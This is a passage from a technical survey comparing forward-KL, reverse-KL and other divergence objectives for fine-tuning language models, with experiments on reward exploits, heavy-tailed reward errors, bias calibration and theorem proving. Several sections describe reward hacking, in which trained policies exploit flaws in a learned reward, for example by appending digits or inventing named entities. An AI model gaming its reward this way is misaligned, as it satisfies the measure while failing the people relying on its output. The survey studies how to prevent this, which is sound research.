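Instead of fixing β, a developer can require a certain average score or success rate, as with the distributional constraints on biographies. In the first example, requiring an average of 1 gives a target with 10% exploits, compared with 69% at β = 1. If scores are never negative, texts that score 10 or more make up at most 10% of any distribution with an average of 1. But in this example only exploits score above 0, so every distribution with that average contains 10% exploits, regardless of the divergence or training algorithm.

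A required success rate can work better with a moderate threshold. In the second example, requiring every text to score at least 2 gives a filtered distribution with 99.9% good texts and 0.1% exploits, because the texts that pass keep the same relative proportions they had in the base model. If the developer raises the threshold to 3, only exploits pass.

A second constraint can block an exploit the developer already knows about. In the second example, requiring an average score of 1 gives a target with 27% good texts and 4.6% exploits. If the developer also holds exploits to their base rate of 0.01%, the target has 50% good texts. The second constraint requires a reliable detector for the exploit and does nothing about exploits the detector misses. In the first example, the two constraints contradict each other, which at least shows the developer that the score measures only the exploit.

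A developer can also inspect the target before training by sampling texts from the base model and weighting each by exp(r(x)/β). If one of 1,000 texts is an exploit, it carries 96% of the total weight at β = 1 and is hard to overlook. But most sets of 1,000 texts contain no exploit. An exploit with a base probability of one in a billion and a score of 30 would make up 99.99% of the target at β = 1, although a developer would need to sample about a billion texts to find one.

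### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme scores can make a KL penalty ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, where for every t > 0, the probability of a score above s exceeds e^(−ts) once s is large enough. They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL(π || a).

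Their proof raises the share of texts that score above s to c/s, which adds at least about c to the average. With c = 10, the cost depends on how quickly the tail shrinks:

| s | New share above s | KL if the base share is 1/s³ | KL if the base share is e^(−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, as in the third column, the policy can reach rarer and higher scores with almost no increase in the KL penalty. If those scores come from errors in the reward, true quality can stay at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

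Z, the base model's average of exp(r(x)/β), is then infinite for every β, so the tilted target does not exist. Requiring an average score above the base model's does not define a target either. For any such average, some distributions that meet it are arbitrarily close to the base model, so none is the closest.

With a maximum text length, rewards are bounded and the target distribution exists, but a few extreme texts can still dominate it. If texts with a total base probability of one in a billion score 1,000 and ordinary texts score around 0, the extreme texts hold about half of the target's probability at β ≈ 48. At that β, a one-point difference between ordinary texts changes their odds by only 2%. A penalty strong enough to suppress the extreme texts therefore also removes most of the useful preference between ordinary ones.

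Filtering for very high rewards fails in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the average quality of texts above the threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. In that limit, even a perfect forward-KL fit to the filtered distribution would produce texts no better on average than the base model's.

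Light-tailed errors are safer, but only under further assumptions. If error and quality are independent and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample where the error depends on quality. Quality follows a standard bell curve, and only texts with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. At high thresholds, nearly all the accepted texts are mediocre ones with large errors. (The paper says that their average quality tends to 0, but it tends to 1, since better texts need smaller errors to pass.)

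The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. An adversarial search found a text that scored about 1.9 points above the average for Llama 2-chat, but that model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse exploits. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward, but warn that this can misrepresent goals with real extremes, such as trading profits.

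Another remedy is to change the form of the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL limit with a limit on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large ratios π(x)/a(x) more heavily. For order 2, the optimal policy is proportional to

a(x) · max( r(x) − c, 0 )

where c depends on how much divergence the developer allows. In the second example with c = 0, this gives 99.5% good texts and 0.5% exploits, whereas the exponential tilt never exceeds 29% good texts. Allowing too much divergence raises c above 2 and leaves only exploits. A developer could also use this formula as an explicit target for forward-KL training.

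Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in GRPO training. They made the proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6 to 10 while keeping their signs. A stronger reward model provided the gold score. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it typically rose and leveled off. A stronger penalty may explain part of the difference, because all runs used β = 1 and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

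*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that for any f-divergence penalty between action distributions, there is a decision problem where a policy improves the penalized proxy objective but lowers the true reward.

### Tests with learned rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard test, in which a gold reward model replaces human labelers and provides the labels for training a proxy reward model. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

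Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, sampled from a fixed tilted target without training the model. Their method, QAlign, is a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, uses the base model to rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result according to the change in reward. More computation brings QAlign closer to the same target, whereas the target of best-of-N changes as N grows. By their approximation, if rewards have a standard deviation of 1, going from 16 to 1,024 samples lowers the equivalent β from about 0.62 to 0.32.

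They used a general-purpose reward model with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks with 1,024 samples per problem:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2% |
| Unweighted vote, no reward model | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |
| DPO-trained model, unweighted vote | 65.6% |

Best-of-N eventually got worse with more computation, while QAlign kept improving. QAlign's fixed target explains only part of this lead, because QAlign also takes a vote over its samples, which removes exploits as long as they are a minority. The weighted vote has the same ideal target as QAlign but approximates it with independent samples from the base model, so it seems to score lower because its approximation is poor.

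*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani et al., 2024) comes closest to testing forward-KL training under a learned reward. It fits a reward-tilted target with a variant of distributional policy gradients. For 32 answers to a prompt, it computes P(x)/q(x) and π(x)/q(x), divides each set of ratios by its sum, and weights each answer by the difference. The division cancels the prompt's partition function. On dialogue, replacing the normalized π(x)/q(x) baseline with an unnormalized one lowered the win rate under the training reward model from 95.4% to 59.1%.

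They also had Mixtral, a separate language model, judge the answers. The win rates against reference answers were:

| Method | Dialogue, training reward | Dialogue, Mixtral | Summaries, training reward | Summaries, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | 54.6% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DPO on reward-model labels | 87.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 60.6% |
| BRAIn | 95.4% | 74.4% | 95.2% | 64.7% |

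On dialogue, switching DPO to reward-model labels raised its score by 33 points when judged by the training reward but did not raise it when judged by Mixtral. Pandey and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking. BRAIn improved under both judges, although its scores under the two still differ by 21 points on dialogue and 30 on summaries. Comparing 32 answers at once instead of in pairs raised the Mixtral win rate on dialogue from 69.3% to 73.9%. Approximating the target distribution more closely therefore helped at the one setting they mainly used, which suggests that answers exploiting the reward did not make up most of that distribution.

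The experiments include no reverse-KL training and no curve of gold reward against KL. Ji and colleagues found that reverse KL did better when they compared DPO and EXO under a shared reward model, but their forward-KL loss only roughly approximates KL(p || π). Other recent work avoids learned rewards. Fawkes and Hartford compare divergences on math problems with checkable answers, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning only for rewards of 0 and 1.

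No experiment seems to have fit the same explicit target with both forward and reverse KL under a learned reward while tracking a better reward throughout training. Such a test would need several values of β, because a policy trained with reverse KL may avoid exploits at one value and produce almost only exploits at another.

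## Experiments on controlled text, bias and calibration

The first direct comparisons between forward-KL training and reward maximization used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and texts of 25 to 40 tokens. These results are now of historical interest, although later papers reused their tasks and baselines. Recent experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, usually with the goal of producing a few kinds of answer in chosen proportions.

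### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 17 pointwise constraints. Nine required a particular word, from "US" (in 0.7% of GPT-2's texts) to "amusing" (in 0.006%). Four required a word from a topic list, such as politics or computers, and four required a classifier's label, such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They compared KL-adaptive DPG with three reinforcement learning methods:

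- REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for passing the test
- REINFORCE, with P(x) as the reward
- Ziegler and colleagues' method, with a reward of 1 for passing and a KL penalty

The experiments measured the pass rate, the forward KL from the target and the divergence KL(π || a) from GPT-2. They also measured diversity with Distinct-1, which detects repeated words within a text, and Self-BLEU-5, which detects phrases that recur across texts. A policy that always writes the same fluent sentence does well on Distinct-1 and very badly on Self-BLEU-5.

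Plain REINFORCE reached a high pass rate fastest but moved very far from GPT-2. Averaged over the tasks, the KL-penalized method had a slightly higher pass rate than DPG, but its texts were less diverse and its training was less stable. DPG had the lowest forward KL. On the "very positive" task, 4,418 of the KL-penalized policy's 10,000 samples were the same sentence about supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were a second sentence. REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward always produced the first of these sentences. This much repetition was not typical of the KL-penalized method, but it often lost diversity across samples in 5 of the 17 tasks.

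DPG's average pass rate was still rising when training stopped but had not reached 100%. To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million GPT-2 texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which needs no importance weights. The model with the lowest validation loss still used the word in only 56% of its texts, and higher rates tended to come with overfitting. DPG's noisy gradients therefore can't be the only cause of the shortfall. The experiment does not separate the effect of the model's limits from that of the small training set.

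Khalifa and colleagues also compared DPG with two methods that steer sentiment in other ways. PPLM changes GPT-2's internal activations as it writes, and CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that responds to control codes. The share of continuations with the requested sentiment was:

| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| DPG | 56% | 51% |
| PPLM | 52% | 14% |
| CTRL, same sampling settings | 28% | 16% |
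| CTRL, its own recommended settings | 78% | 44% |

DPG's texts also had the lowest perplexity, but GPT-2 supplied the perplexity scores, which favors a method designed to stay close to GPT-2.

### How strong the penalized baseline was

In the KL-penalized runs, β started at 0.2 and changed during training to bring KL(π || a) to 6 nats. By the formula for yes-or-no rewards, the target at β = 0.2 contains "amazing" in 13% of texts and "Wikileaks" in 1.2%. Even with the best β, a policy 6 nats from GPT-2 can include "amazing" in at most 91% of texts and "Wikileaks" in at most 70%.

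For common properties, 6 nats is too far from GPT-2. If one text in ten passes, the filtered distribution is only 2.3 nats from GPT-2, and no β gives a target distribution farther away. An automatic rule that aims for 6 nats will keep lowering β until the penalty does little to prevent collapse. The remaining 3.7 nats are enough for the policy to narrow to about a fortieth of the passing texts. Some of the repetition may therefore come from this setting rather than from the penalized objective itself.

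The reinforcement learning methods used batches of 256 texts, while DPG used batches of 2,048, so after the same number of updates DPG had used eight times as many samples.

Khalifa and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal pass rates or equal KL. A policy that includes "amazing" 56% of the time can have a KL divergence from GPT-2 as low as 3.2 nats, while one that includes it 91% of the time must have a divergence of at least 6 nats. DPG's divergence is therefore smaller partly because it satisfies the constraints less often.

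In their paper on reinforcement learning and distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks, again with GPT-2 small. Six tasks had pointwise constraints, two based on single words, two on word lists and two on sentiment labels. Two had distributional constraints. One required half of the biographies to be about women, and the other required a quarter each to be about science, art, sports and business. The remaining two required every biography to be about sports or politics, and half to be about women.

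The six pointwise tasks showed the same pattern as before. REINFORCE passed the tests quickly but lost diversity, while the KL-penalized method lost less diversity but was very unstable in training. DPG stayed closer to the target distribution, and adding a baseline brought it slightly closer and slightly raised its pass rate. Korbak and colleagues did not run the reward-based methods on the other four tasks, because a fixed reward cannot specify what share of samples should have a given property.

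### Bias in generated biographies

Khalifa and colleagues' experiments on biographies also had no competing method. The results were:

| Constraints | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
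| Sports and gender | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art and gender | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business and gender | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science and gender | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

(The paper's running text gives 35.6% for the first result.) Every share that had to change moved toward its goal, and the one already near its goal barely moved. But no experiment reached 50% women, and science, the rarest profession, fell furthest short of its goal. The loose tolerance in fitting λ may explain part of the gap for women, but not all of the gap for scientists, since their pointwise constraint leaves little room for error in the target.

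### Translation, summaries and code

In their paper on conditional DPG, Korbak and colleagues moved from free text to tasks with an input, using T5-small for translation and summarization and the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo for code. They compared conditional DPG with REINFORCE and with a KL-penalized method that adjusted β automatically.

In translation, T5 met the constraint of writing numbers as digits 0.6% of the time. Conditional DPG raised this to about 70% with almost no loss in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. REINFORCE also satisfied the constraint, but it learned to append all the digits to the end of the sentence. The KL-penalized method hardly improved on T5.

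In summarization, conditional DPG increased the number of named entities in the summaries and the proportion of them that appeared in the source document. It also raised ROUGE, a score for overlap with human summaries, although training used no human summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that T5 originally named too few entities. Summaries from REINFORCE contained many more, but they were often irrelevant or invented. The KL-penalized method again stayed very close to T5.

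For code, conditional DPG raised the share of compilable Python functions from about 40% to about 65%. REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which have fewer places for errors. The KL-penalized method produced simple, highly repetitive code, the opposite of its effect with T5. Results were similar on a second code task, which required functions to follow Python's style guide.

The KL-penalized method's opposite failures suggest that β did not suit the tasks. If the base model succeeds 0.6% of the time, a target with 70% success requires β ≈ 0.17. At the same β, a base model that succeeds 40% of the time gives a target with 99.6% success. Choosing β separately for each task would have made the baseline a stronger test.

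### Four divergences with the same target

Go and colleagues ran the best-controlled early comparison. They kept the target and the general training method fixed and changed only the divergence. Their thirteen tasks covered positive sentiment, four required words, gender balance, attitudes toward religious groups, summarization and code.

For sentiment, the reward was the log of a classifier's score and β was 0.1, which makes the target proportional to a(x) times the score to the tenth power. For equal a(x), a text that scores 0.9 is therefore 357 times as likely under the target as one that scores 0.5. Training on reverse KL (KL-penalized reinforcement learning) gave the highest average score and the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the trained model had low entropy. Training on forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon reduced all four divergences,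 and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

The experiments with required words used both filtered and reward-tilted targets. If β was also 0.1 here, 96% of texts in the tilted target for "amazing" contain the word, compared with only 57% for "amusing", so a model can have a low pass rate for a rare word and still fit the tilted target well.

In the task of balancing gender in scientists' biographies, reverse KL came closest to the constraints and forward KL did worst, although forward KL is usually associated with fairness. In the religion task, a classifier scored how favorable each text was. Texts about Muslims averaged 0.385, and the goal was to raise this to 0.568, the average for texts about Christians. Training raised the ratio of the two from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, which closes a little over a third of the gap.

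Jensen–Shannon often beat forward KL even when forward KL was the measure, and forward KL's noisier gradients can explain this. Suppose that all texts fall into three groups:

| Group | Target | Policy | Forward-KL pseudo-reward | Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 39.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| B | 30% | 60% | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 99 | 3.9 |

Fewer than a quarter of batches of 256 texts contain a text from C. When one does, that text's forward-KL weight of 99 is larger than the combined weight of the roughly 154 texts from B. Under Jensen–Shannon, the text from C has less than a tenth of the combined weight of those from B. If the step size has to be small enough to keep training stable with a weight of 99, forward-KL training corrects A and B very slowly. Jensen–Shannon training can correct them steadily. Giving A and B the right proportions also reduces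 the forward KL from 0.50 to 0.37 nats, even if C stays at 0.1%.

Go and colleagues estimated the divergences by importance sampling, so missing modes could distort these comparisons. In one check, however, their estimates of Z converged to the true value.

Go and colleagues plotted alignment against diversity but did not match the runs for reward or KL. Jensen–Shannon was on the frontier in every comparison, so no other divergence beat it on both measures. On the sentiment task, the order of the divergences stayed the same from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Go and colleagues expect this order to hold for larger models, but their largest model is small by current standards.

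### Calibrating categories with MaD-RL

Kulkarni and colleagues bring this comparison to a recent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their method, MaD-RL, samples a group of answers to a prompt, counts how many fall into each category, and rewards each answer according to its category's target share t and current share f:

| Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|
| Squared difference | t − f |
| Forward KL | t/f − 1 |
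| Reverse KL | log(t/f) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((t + f)/(2f)) |

Because these rewards change with the current shares, they can specify 50%, but they do not distinguish between answers in the same category.

In the simplest test, the model had to name one of five listed options, such as one of the five oceans. One target gave all five equal shares, and the other gave a third to each of three options and nothing to the other two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target on new topics was:

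| Training reward | Five equal shares | Three equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.090 | 0.200 |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 | 0.191 |

Forward KL did best under all four measures of divergence, including Jensen–Shannon, the opposite of Go and colleagues' result. This is probably because counting categories limits the weights. With 32 answers per group, any category that appears has a share of at least 1/32, so for a target share of 20% the forward-KL reward cannot exceed 5.4. However, under the even target, 1.9% of forward KL's answers were outside the five options, compared with 0.6% for Jensen–Shannon.

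Kulkarni and colleagues then combined these rewards with a reward for correct answers. The categories were five human languages for mathematics problems and five programming languages for code. Before this training, the model used almost only English and Python, so they first gave it a short round of supervised training so that it could produce all five languages of each kind. When they then used reinforcement learning to reward correctness alone, the model concentrated on Chinese for GSM8K, Spanish for MATH and Python for CodeContests.

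MaD-RL came much closer to the targets, but its answers were less accurate. The ranges below cover the median results for the four divergences and both targets:

| Dataset | Correctness reward only | MaD-RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

The baseline is fair because it had the same starting checkpoint and training budget. Some loss is unavoidable when the target takes probability away from the languages the model performs best in.

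Reverse KL now fit best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Under the even targets, the differences were sometimes too small to distinguish from sampling error. They were clearer in the three combinations where the target excluded two languages, which the reward formulas may explain.

At the start of training on CodeContests, 46.5% of C++ programs were correct, compared with 15.1% of Go programs. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and the KL reward a weight of 0.1, and the target excludes C++ when it currently has a 20% share, the forward-KL reward for C++ is −1. A C++ program then earns 0.9 × 0.465 − 0.1 ≈ 0.32 on average. A Go program earns only 0.14 when Go is at its target share, so the combined reward still favors C++. Reverse KL needs a small positive target for excluded categories to avoid taking the log of zero. With a target of 0.1%, the reverse-KL reward for C++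 is −5.3, and the average combined reward for a C++ program falls to −0.11.

The measured fits at this weight agree with the calculation. The divergence from the target was 0.010 for reverse KL, 0.029 for forward KL and 0.218 for the squared difference. The same weight therefore gives the four divergences very different influence on training, and changing the weight often mattered as much as changing the divergence. The ranking is weak evidence of which divergence would be best if the weight were tuned for each.

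In some runs, MaD-RL also lost a category that should have been common, which fell below 2% of the answers. If all the answers in a group belong to the same category, they receive the same distributional reward, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's average.

### Steering tokens for repeated answers

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* avoids the sampling problem by putting the choice of category into a single token. The model first generates a steering token, such as "male" or "female", and then writes an answer to match. Training minimizes the forward KL between the desired shares and the probabilities of these tokens. Because there are only two to five tokens, the KL can be computed exactly, without importance weights. A second loss, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the model to write answers that fit the token,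 using examples labeled desirable or undesirable.

The researchers tested the method on gender, race and sentiment in answers about 39 occupations. Targets were either even or, for gender, based on official statistics for the UK and US. The average error over six settings, in percentage points, was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 28.0 |
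| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| DPO | 33.3 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| Steering tokens | 8.5 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 |

Prompting alone did not make Qwen2.5-7B produce an even mix of three sentiments. Its error was 44.4 points, the same as for a model that always expresses one sentiment.

Supervised fine-tuning trained on answers in the desired proportions, so it also minimized a forward KL. It was the second-best method, and with Llama-3.1-8B it beat steering tokens on even gender targets. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of calibrating one token exactly, rather than an advantage of forward over reverse KL. Removing the KL term from the steering method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error to about 26 points, while removing KTO raised it to about 12.

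DPO had an error of 50 points on every even gender target, so it always chose the same gender for a given occupation. The paper attributes this to mode-seeking, but the collapse looks more like a training failure than a property of DPO's optimum. With an even target, half of the training pairs prefer a man and half a woman, so the DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's gender ratio. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would have given an error of about 31 points.

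The steering method also worked on occupations outside its training set, with errors of 5 to 13 points. It worked much less well when the attribute was only implicit in a longer text. For stories about a day in the life of a worker, Qwen2.5-7B's error on even gender targets was 34 points for UK occupations and 38 for US ones, the same as without training. Sentiment was easier to control, and the error fell from 42 to 32 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30 to 13 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

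## Experiments on reasoning, diversity and forgetting

Most recent experiments on forward KL train models on problems with checkable answers. Researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k for a large k, such as 256, measures coverage.

Pass@1 and pass@k at larger k can rank models differently. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 10% of attempts. Model A's pass@k is 50% for every k. Model B's is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% at k = 1, 52% at k = 7 and 81% at k = 16.

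On a single problem with success rate s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, so it does not depend on how varied the correct answers are. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a pass@k of 100%. Coverage falls when training pushes the success rate on some problems close to zero, for instance by making the model repeat one wrong answer. Variety among correct answers helps indirectly, since a model that can use several methods of proof has more approaches to try on a new problem.

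### Theorem proving with α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG, which fits the filtered distribution using divergences between forward and reverse KL, on proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 problems known to be solvable, holding out 200 for testing. Each method trained on about 100,000 generated proofs, roughly ten per problem. Each model then generated 256 proofs for each test problem.

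GRPO raised pass@1 far above the base model's, but the base model had overtaken it by pass@16. With α = 0.25, which is closer to forward KL, α-DPG had the highest pass@256 of any method and still improved considerably on the base model's pass@1. A GRPO variant that gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs had a higher pass@1 than α-DPG at this setting, but a lower pass@k from k = 4 onward. With α at 0.995 or above, α-DPG matched the reinforcement learning methods on pass@1, usually with somewhat better coverage. For α of 0.75 and above, the base model caught up with α-DPG at large k.

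Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often each model solved them. GRPO and α = 0.999 both made many medium and hard problems easy (at least 80% of the proofs were correct), but the resulting models failed in 256 attempts to solve some other problems that the base model could solve. On one test problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Models that used a wider range of tactics (the commands that transform a proof goal) and of previously proven lemmas tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

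The comparison across values of α is good evidence that the divergence matters, because the target and the rest of the algorithm stay the same. It provides less evidence about KL-penalized reinforcement learning, because the main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and α-DPG near α = 1 is practically REINFORCE without one. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) to GRPO, it behaved much like α-DPG with α = 0.25. Both improved fewer problems than unpenalized GRPO, but only three problems became unsolvable.

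α = 0.25 still beat the penalized GRPO model across the pass@k curve. The target does not explain that model's lower precision. By the formula for yes-or-no rewards, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by exp(10) ≈ 22,000, so a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has a target success rate of 99.6%. If the code applied β to whole proofs, as the formula assumes, the shortfall must come from training or from generalization to new problems. The evidence also covers only one model and one kind of task, as Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge.

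### Forward-KL penalties toward the base model

Li and colleagues, who blame reverse KL for the decline in coverage, replaced the usual penalty with a forward KL from the base model, KL(a || π). Their method, DPH-RL, treats easy and hard problems differently:

1. Before training, sample several answers to each problem and separate the problems that the base model has nearly mastered from the rest.
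2. For each mastered problem, sample one more answer and store it if it is correct. If it is wrong, drop the problem or move it to the other group.
3. On the unmastered problems, train for reward with no KL penalty.
4. On the mastered problems, minimize KL(a || π), estimated from the stored answers.

The last step is maximum-likelihood training on correct answers from the base model. DPH-RL therefore mixes rejection sampling fine-tuning into reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues describe this as rehearsal, since the model keeps training on what it could already do. The forward-KL version also saves memory because it does not need the base model during training.

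They tested the method on mathematics and database queries with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and reported higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty or no penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. In one test, a model trained with reverse KL wrote solutions in a single style, while one trained with forward KL used several.

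These results do not isolate the effect of KL direction, because DPH-RL also changes which problems the penalty applies to and where the samples come from. With only one stored answer per problem, the loss is lowest for a policy that always repeats that answer, so any wider coverage has to come from generalization across problems.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a closer comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the penalty. They then averaged the results over three sets of competition-style mathematics problems and five random seeds:

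| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| No KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| Forward-KL penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Reverse-KL penalty toward a reshaped base model | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Coverage fell below its starting point only when there was no penalty. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised it by 1.3 points, or about two extra problems out of 234. On the hardest set, results varied about as much between seeds as between the two penalties. GRPO's usual code may also make the two penalties harder to compare, because its standard penalty estimate, K3 in the loss, already gives a forward-KL gradient for each token.

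The last row keeps reverse KL but changes the target. Lee and colleagues multiplied the base model's probabilities by a factor that favors texts with many points of high uncertainty, where several continuations are plausible. Their model had the best precision and coverage in the comparison. Of its correct solutions to the hardest problem set, 3.3% used proof by contradiction, compared with 0.8% for ordinary GRPO. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the choice of target matters more than the direction of KL.

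### Matching a target within a group of answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) as an approximation to forward KL that needs no samples from the full target. For each problem, the policy writes a group of eight answers, and each answer xᵢ gets a target share and a policy share:

pᵢ = exp(15 r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(15 r(xⱼ))

qᵢ = exp(φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(xⱼ))

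where φ(x) is log π(x) divided by the number of tokens. DMPO adds the average squared difference between pᵢ and qᵢ to the GRPO loss. The researchers chose squared error over forward KL because its gradient stays bounded when a policy share approaches zero.

They tested DMPO on ten hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. A valid answer's reward depends on its quality relative to a solution from a conventional algorithm, and an invalid answer has a quality of zero. All the models had about 7 billion parameters:

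| Method | Valid answers, visual problems | Quality, visual problems | Quality, text problems | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% | not reported | 40.2% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% |

With 16 attempts at each visual problem, DMPO reached a quality of 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that DMPO keeps more good solutions available. But DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which they attribute to confident reasoning steps combined with varied strategies.

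The shape of the target offers another explanation. Suppose that one answer in a group has a reward of 0.9 and the other seven have 0.5. The best answer's target share is 98%, but its policy share is close to one-eighth because answers sampled from the same policy have similar average log-probabilities per token. To match the target, the best answer's average would have to be 6 nats per token higher than the others', a very large gap. The matching term therefore keeps pushing toward the best answer, much as reward maximization does. It preserves diversity mainly among answers with nearly equal rewards.

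The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, also give little support to the forward-KL explanation. On the visual problems, the matching term without GRPO reached a quality of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. Replacing the squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%. The improvement required squared error and GRPO together. None of the methods used a KL penalty, so the experiment does not compare DMPO with KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

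### Accuracy, entropy and random drift

Falling entropy is not always a sign of lost diversity. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* splits the entropy of a policy with success rate μ into three parts:

H(π) = h(μ) + μ H(π⁺) + (1 − μ) H(π⁻)

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions of the policy's correct and wrong answers, and h(μ) is the entropy of the yes-or-no outcome, which is at most 0.69 nats. In the paper's experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the correct answers have an entropy of 30 nats and the wrong ones 100, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% lowers the total entropy from 86.5 to 44.5 nats, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

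The paper therefore proposes a penalty on the correct answers alone, called conditional KL:

KL(π⁺ || a⁺)

where a⁺ is the distribution of the base model's correct answers. That is the filtered distribution f, so conditional KL is a reverse KL to the same target that α-DPG uses. It avoids the usual infinity because it leaves wrong answers out. Raising the success rate from 10% to 100% in the right proportions costs 2.3 nats under the ordinary penalty and nothing under conditional KL.

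To estimate the penalty's gradient, the developer takes log(π(x)/a(x)) for each correct answer in a group and subtracts the average over the correct answers. If three correct answers have log ratios of 2, 2 and 5, the results are −1, −1 and 2. Training then discourages only the third answer, whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the others'. Groups with fewer than two correct answers have no penalty.

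The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. Conditional KL with a weight of 1 kept the correct answers about as varied as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3 did, and made the model more accurate. This advantage lasted for 20 passes through the data. Without a penalty, accuracy was higher on tests that resembled the training problems, but performance collapsed on much harder ones. The experiments show that a reverse-KL penalty can preserve variety, though they used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

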